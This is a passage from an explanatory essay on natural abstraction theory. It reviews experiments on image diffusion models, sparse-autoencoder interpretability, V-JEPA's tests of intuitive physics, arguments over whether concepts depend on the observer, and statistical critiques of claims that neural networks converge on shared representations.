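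The update describes the sketch as probably the wrong approach, though it touches on most of the relevant pieces. The commenter suggested counting separately for each input instead of averaging over all the training data. If some parameters store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they can vary freely on most inputs because few inputs require that fact. Seeing which parameters are free on which inputs could then reveal the separate facts and skills inside a network. For an image generator, this would mean looking for parameters that matter only when the picture contains a head.

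## What other image models recover from pixels

Other groups have published detailed experiments on image models, often with the pictures and measurements that Wentworth and Lorell's trials lack. Most of these groups were not testing natural abstraction theory, so conclusions about the theory are largely inferred from their results. A result may show that a pattern is present in the data, that a network finds it, or that it matches a human concept, and good evidence for one of these can be no evidence for another.

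### Two networks trained on different faces

A diffusion model relies on a denoiser, a network that estimates a clean picture from a noisy one. Researchers train it by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of a clean picture x, then adjusting the network to minimize the average squared error of its guess at x from the noisy picture y. The best guess is the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities given y. For example, if a pixel is −1 (dark) or +1 (bright) equally often and σ is 1, the best guess for a noisy value of 0.5 is 0.46.

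A perfect denoiser f* contains everything there is to know about the distribution of noisy pictures, because

∇ log p(y) = (f*(y) − y) / σ²

The left-hand side is the direction in which the probability of a noisy picture increases fastest. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise, moves slightly in that direction, and repeats this with less and less noise.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, each 80 by 80 pixels. Each network had 7.6 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They then started both networks in a pair from the same noise. With up to 100 training pictures each, the networks reproduced faces from their own training sets. With 1,000, the results still resembled training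 faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled any face in either set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues concluded that with enough data the learned distribution stops depending on which pictures the network saw. This is good evidence that the patterns in such a model are not accidents of the sample. The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes that they agree about the probabilities of what they observe, and this result makes that assumption look more realistic, because two networks with no training pictures in common came close to such agreement. But both networks had the same design, and the agreement was about outputs. Like Wentworth's two generators of digits, they could agree on every picture and still represent faces differently.

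To see what the networks had learned, the team calculated how the denoised picture changes when the noisy one changes slightly. For networks of this type, the output splits into a sum of patterns:

f(y) = Σ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

Each eₖ is a pattern of light and dark across the picture, and ⟨y, eₖ⟩ is how much of that pattern y contains. The denoiser keeps a pattern if λₖ is near 1 and removes it if λₖ is near 0. For faces, the patterns it kept were ripples that ran along contours and across smooth areas, and people have no everyday words for these ripples.

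Each picture in a second dataset showed one disk, and five numbers determined the whole picture: two for the disk's position, one for its size, and one each for the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns and remove the rest. The trained network's five strongest patterns closely matched the ideal ones, so it had found the five-number summary, at least for small changes. But it also kept some ripples that it should have removed, and their number grew as the noise fell. Finding the right five-dimensional space also doesn't settle which five axes to use, and Locatello and colleagues proved that pictures alone can't settle this.

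The team also rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way. This loses no information, and in principle a learner could recover most of the original layout. The network still did much worse than on ordinary faces. So a network can fail to find a pattern that is present in the data, and this one relied on a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

The ripples also seem to depend partly on the network's design. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence for them in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in a picture, but not in a transformer, the design that most language models use. The ripples still suit many pictures. On artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth edges, the convolutional networks came close to the best achievable error, which is known for such images.

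### Pictures made from patches

A perfect denoiser for a finite training set could only reproduce the training pictures. Its guess is a weighted average of them, and the weight of each picture pᵢ is proportional to

exp(−‖y − pᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

If the squared distances from y to the two nearest training pictures differ by 10, the nearer picture gets 148 times the weight of the other when σ = 1, and about 485 million times the weight when σ = 0.5. As the noise falls further, the nearest picture's share of the weight approaches 100%. A diffusion model that makes new pictures must therefore be failing at its training task in some useful way.

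*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) traces this failure to two restrictions on convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears. The best denoiser under these restrictions calculates its weights the same way as before, but by comparing the patch around each noisy pixel with every patch of that size in the training set. It then estimates the pixel as the weighted average of the central pixels of those patches. This denoiser needs no training, but the size of the neighbourhood at each noise level has to be measured from real networks.

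In their simplest example, the training set has one all-black picture and one all-white one, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The formula can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel matches the majority of the patch around it. Stripes satisfy this rule if they are two pixels wide, but not if they are one pixel wide. Two training pictures therefore lead to an enormous number of new ones, all mosaics of training patches.

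Kamb and Ganguli then compared the formula's pictures with those of trained networks that started from the same noise. They used pictures of handwritten digits, clothes and faces, as well as CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the match by r², the share of the variation in the network's pixels that the formula accounts for. The median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each dataset. For faces, the formula matched one of the two network designs better if patches could come only from the same position in the training pictures, presumably because eyes and mouths are always in about the same place.

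The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in the process, each neighbourhood is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a trouser leg without being influenced by the parts where two legs are already forming.

A picture that looks like a pair of trousers doesn't show that the network contains anything corresponding to trousers. I think this is the most important warning in these studies for anyone who hopes to find concepts inside an image generator. A summary of the whole garment should include the number of legs, which these networks often got wrong while getting the cloth right. The warning has limits, since the pictures were tiny and neighbourhoods are much larger early in the process, when the overall layout forms.

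The formula is also less accurate for networks with attention layers, which let each part of a picture draw directly on every other part. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, its median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only memorises. The network often produced a recognisable object where the formula gave a jumble of patches in roughly the same colours. Representing whole objects may therefore depend on attention, but Kamb and Ganguli left its exact role to later work.

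Others disputed where the small neighbourhoods come from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argued that the cause is correlations between pixels in the data rather than the convolutional design. Their evidence includes the *Wiener filter*, the best denoiser that can only add up pixel values with fixed weights. It needs just the average picture and C, the table of covariances between pixels:

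f(y) = μ + C(C + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

Suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1, and so does the noise in each. If the pixels' correlation is 0.8, as for close neighbours, the filter estimates the first pixel's difference from its average as 0.40 times its own noisy difference plus 0.24 times the other's. If the correlation is only 0.1, the other pixel's weight drops to 0.025. The filter gives distant pixels little weight because they are weakly correlated, although it isn't designed to favour neighbours.

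The neighbourhoods change with the data, as this explanation predicts. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), they are local for ordinary photographs but not for faces aligned to the same position. Invisible changes to the training pictures' statistics also changed which pixels a network relied on. This supports the view that locality is a pattern in the data. The shuffled faces show that a convolutional design matters too, because the network couldn't properly use the correlations that remained.

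The Wiener filter looks surprisingly good in a later comparison. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, generated 1,000 pictures with each of several methods and compared them with the pictures a trained network made from the same starting noise. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10.

| Method | r² | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of whole training pictures | −0.14 | 17.90 |
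| Training patches from the same position only | 0.58 | 7.17 |
| Training patches from any position | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Patches shaped by pixel correlations | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Tuned patches, with extra generated pictures | 0.76 | 3.70 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |

The second and third rows show Kamb and Ganguli's formulas. They score lower here partly because these networks have attention layers, so the scores don't contradict the original results. The Wiener filter beats both formulas although it uses only averages and covariances, and a model built from those can't represent a dog or a lorry. An r² of 0.7 on small pictures therefore shows mainly that a method gets the broad areas of light and colour right. Any representation of objects would have to show up in the difference between a trained network and the filter, which is about a quarter of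 the variation. Niedoba and colleagues report that pictures from their best method still lack the global coherence of a network's pictures.

### Adding noise until the class changes

A trained diffusion model can also show how the patterns in pictures are organised. If you add a little noise to a photograph of a dog and let the model remove it, you get the same dog back, but if you add a lot, you get an unrelated picture. In *A phase transition in diffusion models reveals the hierarchical nature of data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2025) studied what happens at intermediate noise levels.

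They first worked out the answer for artificial data with a known hierarchy, in which a class determines large features, those determine smaller ones, and so on down to the equivalent of pixels. As noise increases, the chance of recovering the original class drops suddenly at a certain level, while the chance of recovering the smallest features falls gradually over the whole range. Just past that level, the new picture therefore belongs to a different class but keeps some of the original picture's details. They found the same behaviour in a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by using a separate classifier to compare each original picture with its new version.

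A simplified hierarchy shows why the drop is sudden. Suppose a picture has 243 details, in groups of three, and that a group survives the noise if at least two of its details do. The groups form larger groups of three in the same way, up to the whole picture five levels above. If each member of a group survives with probability p, independently of the others, the group survives with probability

3p² − 2p³

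If 60% of details survive, 65% survive at the next level up, then 72%, 80%, 90%, and the whole survives 97% of the time. If 40% of details survive, the whole survives only 3% of the time, because each level magnifies the modest difference in details. In the second case, the class is almost certainly lost, but the surviving details could end up in a picture of something else.

A sudden change of class can also happen without a hierarchy. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same kind of transition for data that form just two fuzzy clusters, with no levels in between. There, the noise wipes out nearly all the individual details before it hides the cluster, because the cluster affects every pixel slightly and the evidence adds up across pixels. The better evidence for a hierarchy in photographs is that details survive after the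 class is lost. This bears on the first claim, that the pattern is in the data, and to some extent on the third, since people labelled the class that changes. But the classifier learned those labels, so the experiment couldn't have detected a sudden change in something people have no word for.

Liu and colleagues also came close to measuring mediation in a large image generator. They call their main assumption the common-cause hypothesis. For a patch A, its immediate surroundings B, the rest of the picture C and a label S, it requires that

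I(A; C | B, S) ≤ (1 − α) · I(A; C | B)

for some α between 0 and 1. In words, knowing the label removes at least a fraction α of the information that the patch shares with distant parts beyond what its surroundings reveal. With α = 1, the label would explain all of it, much as a mediator does. Stripes on a zebra's neck and on its hindquarters go together because both come from the same species. Some labels work the other way. If the label is the total number of objects in the picture, knowing it makes distant parts more informative about each other, since more objects on the left then means fewer on the right.

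The team ran Stable Diffusion 3 with and without access to distant parts of the picture and measured how much its predictions changed. They repeated this with written descriptions of 64 scenes. On average, five-word descriptions reduced the change by 20.7%, those of 15 to 17 words by 23.4%, and those of 35 to 39 words by 24.4%.

Those percentages compare predictions, so they aren't fractions of the shared information in bits. But they suggest that words explain some, but not most, of what distant parts of a picture have in common. A description seven times as long barely helped. If a natural latent exists for these scenes, it probably contains many details that people don't usually mention, such as the exact lighting and camera angle. The generator had also learned from captions, so the 24% may be higher than it would be for a model trained on pictures alone.

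### A car's position inside a network

The evidence so far has come from networks' inputs and outputs. Goodfire looked inside a small network trained on the mountain car, a simulation in which a car in a valley has to get to the top of a hill. The network received the current state and a random push to the left or right, and learned to predict the next picture.

The researchers collected the network's internal numbers for pictures with the car in different places and plotted them as points. The points formed a curved string, and neighbouring car positions gave neighbouring points. To check whether the network used this string, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to it and moved the internal numbers along the curve. As they did this, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill.

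Moving in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture. Some straight lines also crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position for that part.

Pictures themselves behave in a similar way, which may be part of the reason. Suppose the car is ten pixels wide and the background is plain. Measured pixel by pixel, a frame with the car at pixel 100 is as far from a frame with it at pixel 120 as from one with it at pixel 300, because the cars don't overlap in either case. The average of two such frames shows two half-transparent cars rather than one car in the middle. A straight line between the frames therefore leaves the set of possible pictures at once, and an encoder has to straighten that set out.

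This is the cleanest evidence in these studies that a network trained on pictures finds a variable that people also use. The curve has only one dimension, so the usual problem of rotation, where position gets mixed with another axis, can't arise. But the world had only one moving object against a fixed background, and the researchers knew in advance to look for position. They also gave no figures for how accurately the car followed the curve. On a street with twenty cars, someone would first have to work out which numbers belong to which car.

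Wentworth and Lorell's image editor may have failed because the network stored a head's position along a curve, and an edit in a straight line would leave that curve. The result makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it, since nobody has reported looking for such a curve in their generator.

### Sparse autoencoders and editing by concept

Editing of roughly the kind they wanted does work in at least one large image generator. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes a tool for SDXL-Turbo, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. Users paint a concept such as a boat onto a canvas, move it or erase it, and the model generates a matching picture.

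The tool works at a layer where the model settles the overall composition. There, the picture is a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each described by a list of 1,280 numbers. Single numbers in such a list rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a small second network that rewrites each list v as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = the largest few entries of max(0, Ev + b)
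v ≈ Dz + c

The first step scores every feature in the dictionary, sets negative scores to zero and keeps only the highest. The second rebuilds the list by multiplying each remaining feature's direction by its score and adding the results. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the rebuilt lists as accurate as possible. Here, the dictionary had 10,240 features and each patch could use ten on average, more for complicated patches and fewer for plain ones. Training doesn't specify which features to find, only that most should be absent from most patches.

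The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, label each feature from pictures that the generator made using that feature. Many features were recognisable, including hats, buildings and vehicles, and some were surprisingly specific, such as the Bitcoin logo and Munch's *The Scream*. Others stood for actions, such as putting one's hands to one's face in distress, which gave a monkey raised paws instead of human hands. A feature for squaring up to fight, painted between two animals, made them face each other and bare their teeth.

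A few features recorded only a patch's position, such as one of the four corners or the top edge. Their automatic labels were often meaningless or misleading, because there is no good way to draw "top edge".

Hundreds of features are active in a typical picture, far too many to edit by hand. The researchers therefore grouped them with *non-negative matrix factorisation*. They put the scores in a table V, with a row for each of the 256 patches and a column for each feature, and approximated it by a product of two much smaller tables without negative numbers:

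V ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a factor, which is a mixture of features, and W records how strongly each factor is present in each patch. With three factors, one picture split into a galloping horse, background trees and a grassy field. Dragging the horse means moving its values in W to other patches.

No single feature in the autoencoder's dictionary represented a whole cat's head. Separate features represented cats' eyes, the fur around a cat's face and close-ups of cats. The factorisation recovered the whole head as a mixture of features, but the mixture depended on the picture. Painting with that mixture produced a good cat's head, while painting with its strongest feature alone produced a strange creature. Someone also had to choose the number of factors, and Goodfire recommends three to eight because those give the most intuitive results. Choosing the number this way makes the tool better,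 but it weakens the factors as evidence that the network and people divide up a picture in the same way.

Sparse autoencoders have particular trouble with curves. Suppose a network stores an angle as a point on a circle, and only one feature may be active at a time. With n evenly spaced features, the worst error is sin(180°/n) times the circle's radius, which is 26% of the radius for 12 features and 3% for 100. Adding features reduces the error by dividing the circle into shorter pieces, but no single feature shows that the pieces form a circle. Goodfire found this in a language model that arranges words ending in sounds like "-ore" along a curve by how well they rhyme. The autoencoder broke the curve into 23 features with labels like "Words beginning with 'Hor'", which don't mention rhyme. An autoencoder trained on the mountain car might likewise learn a separate feature for each stretch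 of the hill.

This supports Wentworth's complaint that researchers who look only for sparse features will split other patterns into pieces. But the painting tool shows that the pieces can be good enough to work with. How the pieces relate to natural latents is an open question. If one factor is active across all the patches of a horse, each patch reveals it, which resembles redundancy. Testing mediation would require checking whether the patches become independent once the factors are known, which Goodfire had no reason to measure. SDXL-Turbo also learned from captioned pictures, so some of its agreement with human concepts may come from the captions.

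### Pixels as input and pixels as target

The generators above take in pixels (or a compressed version of them) and have to produce pixels. But a network can also learn from raw video by predicting something more abstract than the next frame, and what it predicts affects which patterns are useful to learn.

In a 256 by 256 pixel video of a ball rolling in front of a tree on a windy day, the ball covers 20 by 20 pixels, or 0.6% of the frame, and the leaves fill most of the rest. If the training task weights every pixel equally, predicting the ball's path perfectly improves a network's score very little, even though that path is the most predictable and useful fact in the video. The leaves produce a large error that no network can remove.

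V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, predicts learned features instead of pixels. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts of a video into a list of numbers. A second network uses that list to predict the numbers that an encoder would give for the hidden parts. If the second network can't predict the exact position of each leaf on a tree, the encoder can learn to leave those positions out.

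An encoder that gave the same numbers for every video would make prediction perfect but learn nothing. V-JEPA prevents this by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training doesn't adjust directly. Natural abstraction theory has a similar problem, since a constant is perfectly redundant across all parts of a scene. Predicting features from other parts of a video rewards information that several parts share, which is roughly the theory's redundancy condition. To ensure that the shared information is worth having, the theory also requires mediation, which means that the information must explain everything the parts share. V-JEPA has no equivalent requirement for its features.

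*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025) tested V-JEPA with a method from research on babies, who look longer at events that seem impossible. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In one kind of impossible video, an object goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen drops. The researchers measured how far the model's predicted features were from the actual ones. They scored the model as correct on a pair if the error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would be right half the time.

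V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of computer-made scenes that test whether a model has learned that objects persist, keep their shape and move continuously. On two other sets, it scored 66% and 62%. A model that predicted pixels did little better than chance, as did language models that could process video, though these were from 2024 or earlier. Versions of V-JEPA trained on only about a week of video still did better than chance.

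This result mainly supports the second of the three claims. A network can learn persistence from ordinary video without labels or captions, and the theory's account of single objects, such as the teacup, depends on persistence. The scores of 66% and 62% are a reason not to call this a general grasp of objects. The test also measures only surprise, so it doesn't show whether anything inside the network stands for a particular hidden ball, in the way the curve stood for the car.

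The comparison also doesn't prove that predicting pixels held the other model back. A different group built that model, so it differed in more than what it was trained to predict. Its surprise was measured as error in pixels, and a missing ball may change fewer pixels than a flickering shadow does, so the model could have represented the ball well and still failed the test.

Still, the result separates learning from pixels and reproducing them, which the argument for starting from pixels treats as one thing. Wentworth's premises are about what a network learns from, and they apply to V-JEPA as much as to an image generator, because both start from measurements that nobody has sorted into concepts. None of the premises requires the network to reproduce those measurements. The theory's aim is to keep what helps predict distant parts of the world and drop the rest, and a network that has to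 reproduce every detail of an image can't drop much.

An image editor, however, has to draw the leaves. Predicting features is also risky because the encoder may discard a detail that is hard to predict but important, such as the number on a bus. Researchers who study such a model would learn which patterns the encoder keeps, but they would still have to check whether it keeps them because of the structure of the world or because of the training task.

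## Whether the patterns depend on the observer

Besides its training task, other features of a learner can determine which patterns it finds. Its sensors limit what it can detect, its goals affect what is worth tracking, and the structure of its mind affects what it can learn. Alfred Harwood, who later helped to find the mistake about resampling, argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. He suspects that for any concept someone names, he could design an observer that lacks it.

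### An observer with only a sense of smell

Harwood starts with two observers that have the same goals and explore the same world. One has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, so only the first will form the concept "blue". In his extreme case, a blind and deaf person with only a sense of smell would presumably form different concepts from a sighted person who can't smell. Harwood expects defenders of the hypothesis to dismiss these examples, because they implicitly assume that both observers receive about the same information.

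One defender, replying under the post, rejected that excuse and argued that observers with very different senses should still converge, but need to be more capable to do so. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them. Another commenter pointed out that deaf-blind people have learned to follow speech by touching a speaker's face.

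An instrument can make up for what an observer cannot detect, as the two cameras show. Suppose a bicycle is equally likely to be pale yellow, pale blue, dark red or dark green. The colour camera gets 2 bits from any patch of the frame, while the other camera shows only light or dark grey, which is 1 bit. If its owner takes a second photograph through red glass, yellow looks brighter than blue and red looks brighter than green, so the two grey photographs together give the full 2 bits. The observer with only a sense of smell has a much harder task. A steel chair has almost no smell, but it slightly changes how the wind carries other smells around the room. In principle, the observer could work out the chair's shape from those changes, but only with very good measurements and a lot of time.

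In a 2024 conversation, Wentworth accepted that natural abstractions initially depend on the observer's sensors. Sensors determine which states of the world an observer can tell apart, and a natural abstraction summarises that information, so observers with different sensors may form different summaries. He expects these differences to shrink as observers build thermal cameras and other instruments, because each new instrument lets them tell apart states that their original senses could not.

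The hypothesis allows a mole and a hawk to have different concepts. It would be in doubt if two observers could both build any instrument they wanted, studied the same garden for centuries, and still relied on different concepts. But whenever two observers disagree, defenders can reply that one of them isn't capable enough yet. To make a real prediction, they would have to specify beforehand how capable the observers must be.

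### One board, two goals

To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood describes a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, which start out randomly black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. Player A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Player B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4 by 4 square. Both see the whole board and have to use short programs. A will probably learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while B will learn "rim" and "inner square".

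These concepts are statistically independent. Of all 36 pixels, 20 are on the rim, and of the 18 in the top half, 10 are. Both fractions are 5/9, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives zero bits of information about whether it is on the rim.

The defender agreed that this is the right kind of evidence, and that a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But the goals have to reward general abilities that the agents then acquire, and Harwood's players need only one trick each. Another commenter objected that the halves and the rim are features of the scoring, not the board. On a random board, no pixel carries information about any other, so there is no natural latent to find.

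The same commenter suggested having both players play on one board. A then has to predict what B will do, which requires the concept "rim". Now suppose an observer who doesn't care about either score sees a set of finished boards, half played by A alone and half by B alone. A and B leave opposite colours on 18 of the pixels (the top part of the rim and the bottom part of the inner square), so the observer can tell who played from any one of them. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent between the left and right sides of the board. In the same way, a concept that only a few agents care about can become natural for everyone else if those agents have enough influence on the world.

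Wentworth has a stronger answer for a gas. The person he was talking to pointed out that the pressure is no help to someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour. Wentworth replied that observers don't get to choose which quantities they can track and that, because of chaos, even someone with this goal has no better summary of the gas than the usual one. An observer's goals can lead them to throw away more information, but don't affect which quantities are predictable.

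Outside physics, the argument relies on abstractions reducing the computing power or data an agent needs. The defender conceded that an agent could do without abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take exponentially more of either. Harwood's game shows the difference on a small scale. A player with a separate rule for each colour of each pixel needs 72 rules, while one with the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" needs 4. On a board with a million pixels, the first player would need 2 million rules and the second would still need 4.

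Saving effort explains why A would use some abstraction, but not why A and B would use the same one. To explain the match, Wentworth appeals to goals that only become clear later. In a board game whose winning condition stays secret until near the end, every player benefits from gathering resources and information early. An agent that doesn't yet know its later goals should likewise learn many abstractions and be able to pick up others when it needs them.

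Harwood's example of honeybees shows what this defence gives up. Bees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers, and people needed years of study to understand the dance. Harwood concludes that people share the bees' concept only if they set out to learn it. One of his critics draws the opposite lesson, since people learned it without having any of the bees' goals. They are addressing different claims, one about whether people *can* learn the concept and the other about whether they *use* it. People can learn it, but most don't use it. The original convergence claim covered both learning and use, while Wentworth claimed in the conversation that people can pick up almost any natural abstraction if they need it. Wentworth's claim is more plausible, but Harwood is right that it is weaker.

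Harwood also worries that adding conditions about sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals will eventually reduce the hypothesis to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts. Alex Altair suggested to him that measuring how quickly concepts change as goals change could avoid this. If small changes to an agent's goals barely affected its concepts, and only enormous changes produced very different ones, it would make sense to call the concepts natural. Harwood hadn't found anyone who had measured this. The defender made the related prediction that even weak agents should choose from one discrete set of abstractions. Finding agents whose concepts form a continuum would count against this prediction.

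### Minds with different structures

Some differences in structure are just differences in ability. Harwood gives the example of a tarantula that is elected president of Bulgaria but still has no good concept of Bulgaria. The hypothesis allows for this, because it doesn't require every brain to be large enough for every concept. Two systems that are about equally good at a task but learn different concepts are a harder case for it.

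*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on the design of the network as well as on the pictures. Its evidence comes from image classifiers, which can mistake a slightly altered apple for a toaster. In the work it describes, researchers partly fixed this by giving a classifier several copies of each picture at different resolutions and requiring consistent answers. The classifier became much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled it made sense to people. For example, when a picture of a cloud was altered so that the classifier saw a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white parts became snow.

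However, the extra requirement may come from the world. An animal sees objects at many sizes as it walks around. A classifier trained on separate still photographs misses most of this variation, and the extra copies restore some of it. Researchers could test this explanation by training an ordinary network on video from a moving camera. If the network also became hard to fool, it would have learned the consistency from the world, and the example would support natural abstractions. If networks with different designs still had different concepts after training on the same rich video, and each predicted equally well using about the same resources, that would be strong evidence against natural abstractions.

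### Too many natural abstractions

Even if concepts depend very little on the observer, there may be too many of them. Steiner objects that people have many concepts of "human values", which belong to different ways of describing people. If one of these concepts is natural, most of the others probably are too, and they might even form a continuum. An engineer who hopes to find human values inside an AI system would then have to choose between many similar concepts, and the structure of the world wouldn't determine which one to choose.

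*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a 2022 reply, proposes that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning methods favour it and the simpler it is to locate in a good description of the world. The most natural version of human values would then be a minimal one that captures what the different versions share. A commenter asked what anyone could use this minimal version for. The answer, given without an argument, was that a powerful system could safely aim at it.

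That seems too optimistic. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure, another thinks it's getting what you want, and a third thinks it's health and friendship. All three agree that toothache is bad. They disagree about a machine that gives its user constant pleasure, so the views they share don't settle whether to build one. A powerful system looking for the best possible outcome is likely to consider many such cases.

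Steiner's objection has a better answer if the concepts are discrete. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one concept out of a thousand, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. People would still have to know the answers, and some of the questions would be about things like the pleasure machine. If the concepts form a continuum, a finite number of yes-or-no questions could narrow the range but couldn't single out one concept exactly.

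### How to compare two networks

Studies of trained networks seem to offer a more direct test of whether different learners find the same patterns. Researchers give two networks the same items and check whether the items have the same relationships to each other in both networks. They can't compare the networks' internal numbers directly, because one network may use 1,000 numbers for each item and the other 4,000, and the order of the numbers means nothing.

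One measure compares nearest neighbours. For each item, it takes the k items with the most similar internal numbers in each network, and calculates what fraction of the two lists match:

overlap = average over all items of (neighbours in common) / k

If one network's three nearest neighbours for a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat, and the other's are a wolf, a cat and a bone, the overlap for the dog is 2/3.

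Another measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), uses all the internal numbers at once. Let X and Y be tables with a row for each item and a column for each internal number, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a table's entries. It is 1 if the two networks arrange the items in exactly the same way, apart from rotation and overall size.

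Early studies of this kind mostly compared vision models with each other. Quanta Magazine notes that a 2021 paper named one of their findings the "Anna Karenina scenario", after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, because successful models seemed alike while each unsuccessful one failed in its own way. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola extended the idea to different kinds of data. They claimed that networks with different designs, tasks and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was that more capable language models were more similar to vision models. They tested this by giving 1,024 pictures to the vision models and matching text to the language models.

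### What is left after correcting for chance

That evidence now looks considerably weaker. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the neighbour measure on 1,024 pairs picks up only coarse structure. When they used more pairs, the overlap fell sharply unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion. The nearest 1% is about ten neighbours in a set of a thousand items, but 10,000 in a set of a million, which might include most kinds of animal. Two networks could agree that a spaniel belongs in that group and still disagree about which animals are most like a spaniel. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, similarity no longer rises with the model's strength.

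Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks get higher scores even when they have nothing in common. Suppose each network's numbers are random, independent and Gaussian, with d numbers for each of n items. The expected CKA is not zero but roughly

d / (n + d)

With 1,024 items, that baseline is 0.09 for networks with 100 numbers per item, 0.49 for 1,000 and 0.80 for 4,000. The numbers in real networks are correlated with each other, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The baseline for the neighbour measure is much lower, at k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours, and doesn't depend on the size of the network.

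Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the highest score. This also favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs to try. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their scores aren't independent and the real difference is smaller, but the method still makes deeper networks look more alike than they are.

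To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one network's items, so that a picture of a dog might go with a description of a bridge, and recalculated the score. They repeated this many times to find which scores are typical when there is no real relationship. They then chose a threshold near the high end of the shuffled scores, set any score below it to zero, and rescaled the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. When they reported the best pair of layers, they also used the best pair from each shuffle.

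After the correction, the trend towards greater similarity in measures like CKA largely disappeared. The overlap in neighbours remained well above chance, even between vision and language models, but the networks didn't agree on how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which things are near each other.

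*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and uses the size of their similarities. The networks might therefore order distances similarly across all the items, not just among near neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that better performance goes with greater similarity between networks only under the neighbour measure.

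Other critics question what the similarity would mean even if it were strong. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data match, but argues that representations can't converge to reality because reality isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something inside a network responds to dogs and also to wolves on dark nights, it might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "dog or wolf in the dark". Correlations aren't enough to determine which is right, and two networks could share the ambiguity. The paper suggests looking at how a network uses its representations in a task.

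None of these scores is quite the right measure for natural abstraction theory. Two networks can hold the same information but represent it with completely different neighbours, and they would still agree in the sense used by the theorem on translation between agents. Networks can also share neighbours without sharing concepts. For example, two networks can both represent dogs as more like wolves than bridges, but draw the boundary of "dog" in different places. The studies have found some real agreement between networks, but it is coarser than the early results suggested, and it is still unclear whether it comes from the world.

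### Shared photographs or a shared world

The networks may agree only because their data, designs and training are similar. People took the photographs, usually of things they found interesting, with cameras designed for the colours human eyes can see. People also wrote the text, often about the same things. A vision model and a language model that both learn about cars are learning from material made by people who drive, photograph and discuss cars. Most of the networks also have similar designs and learn in small steps. Even the denoisers trained on separate sets of faces shared a design and learned from the same kind of photograph.

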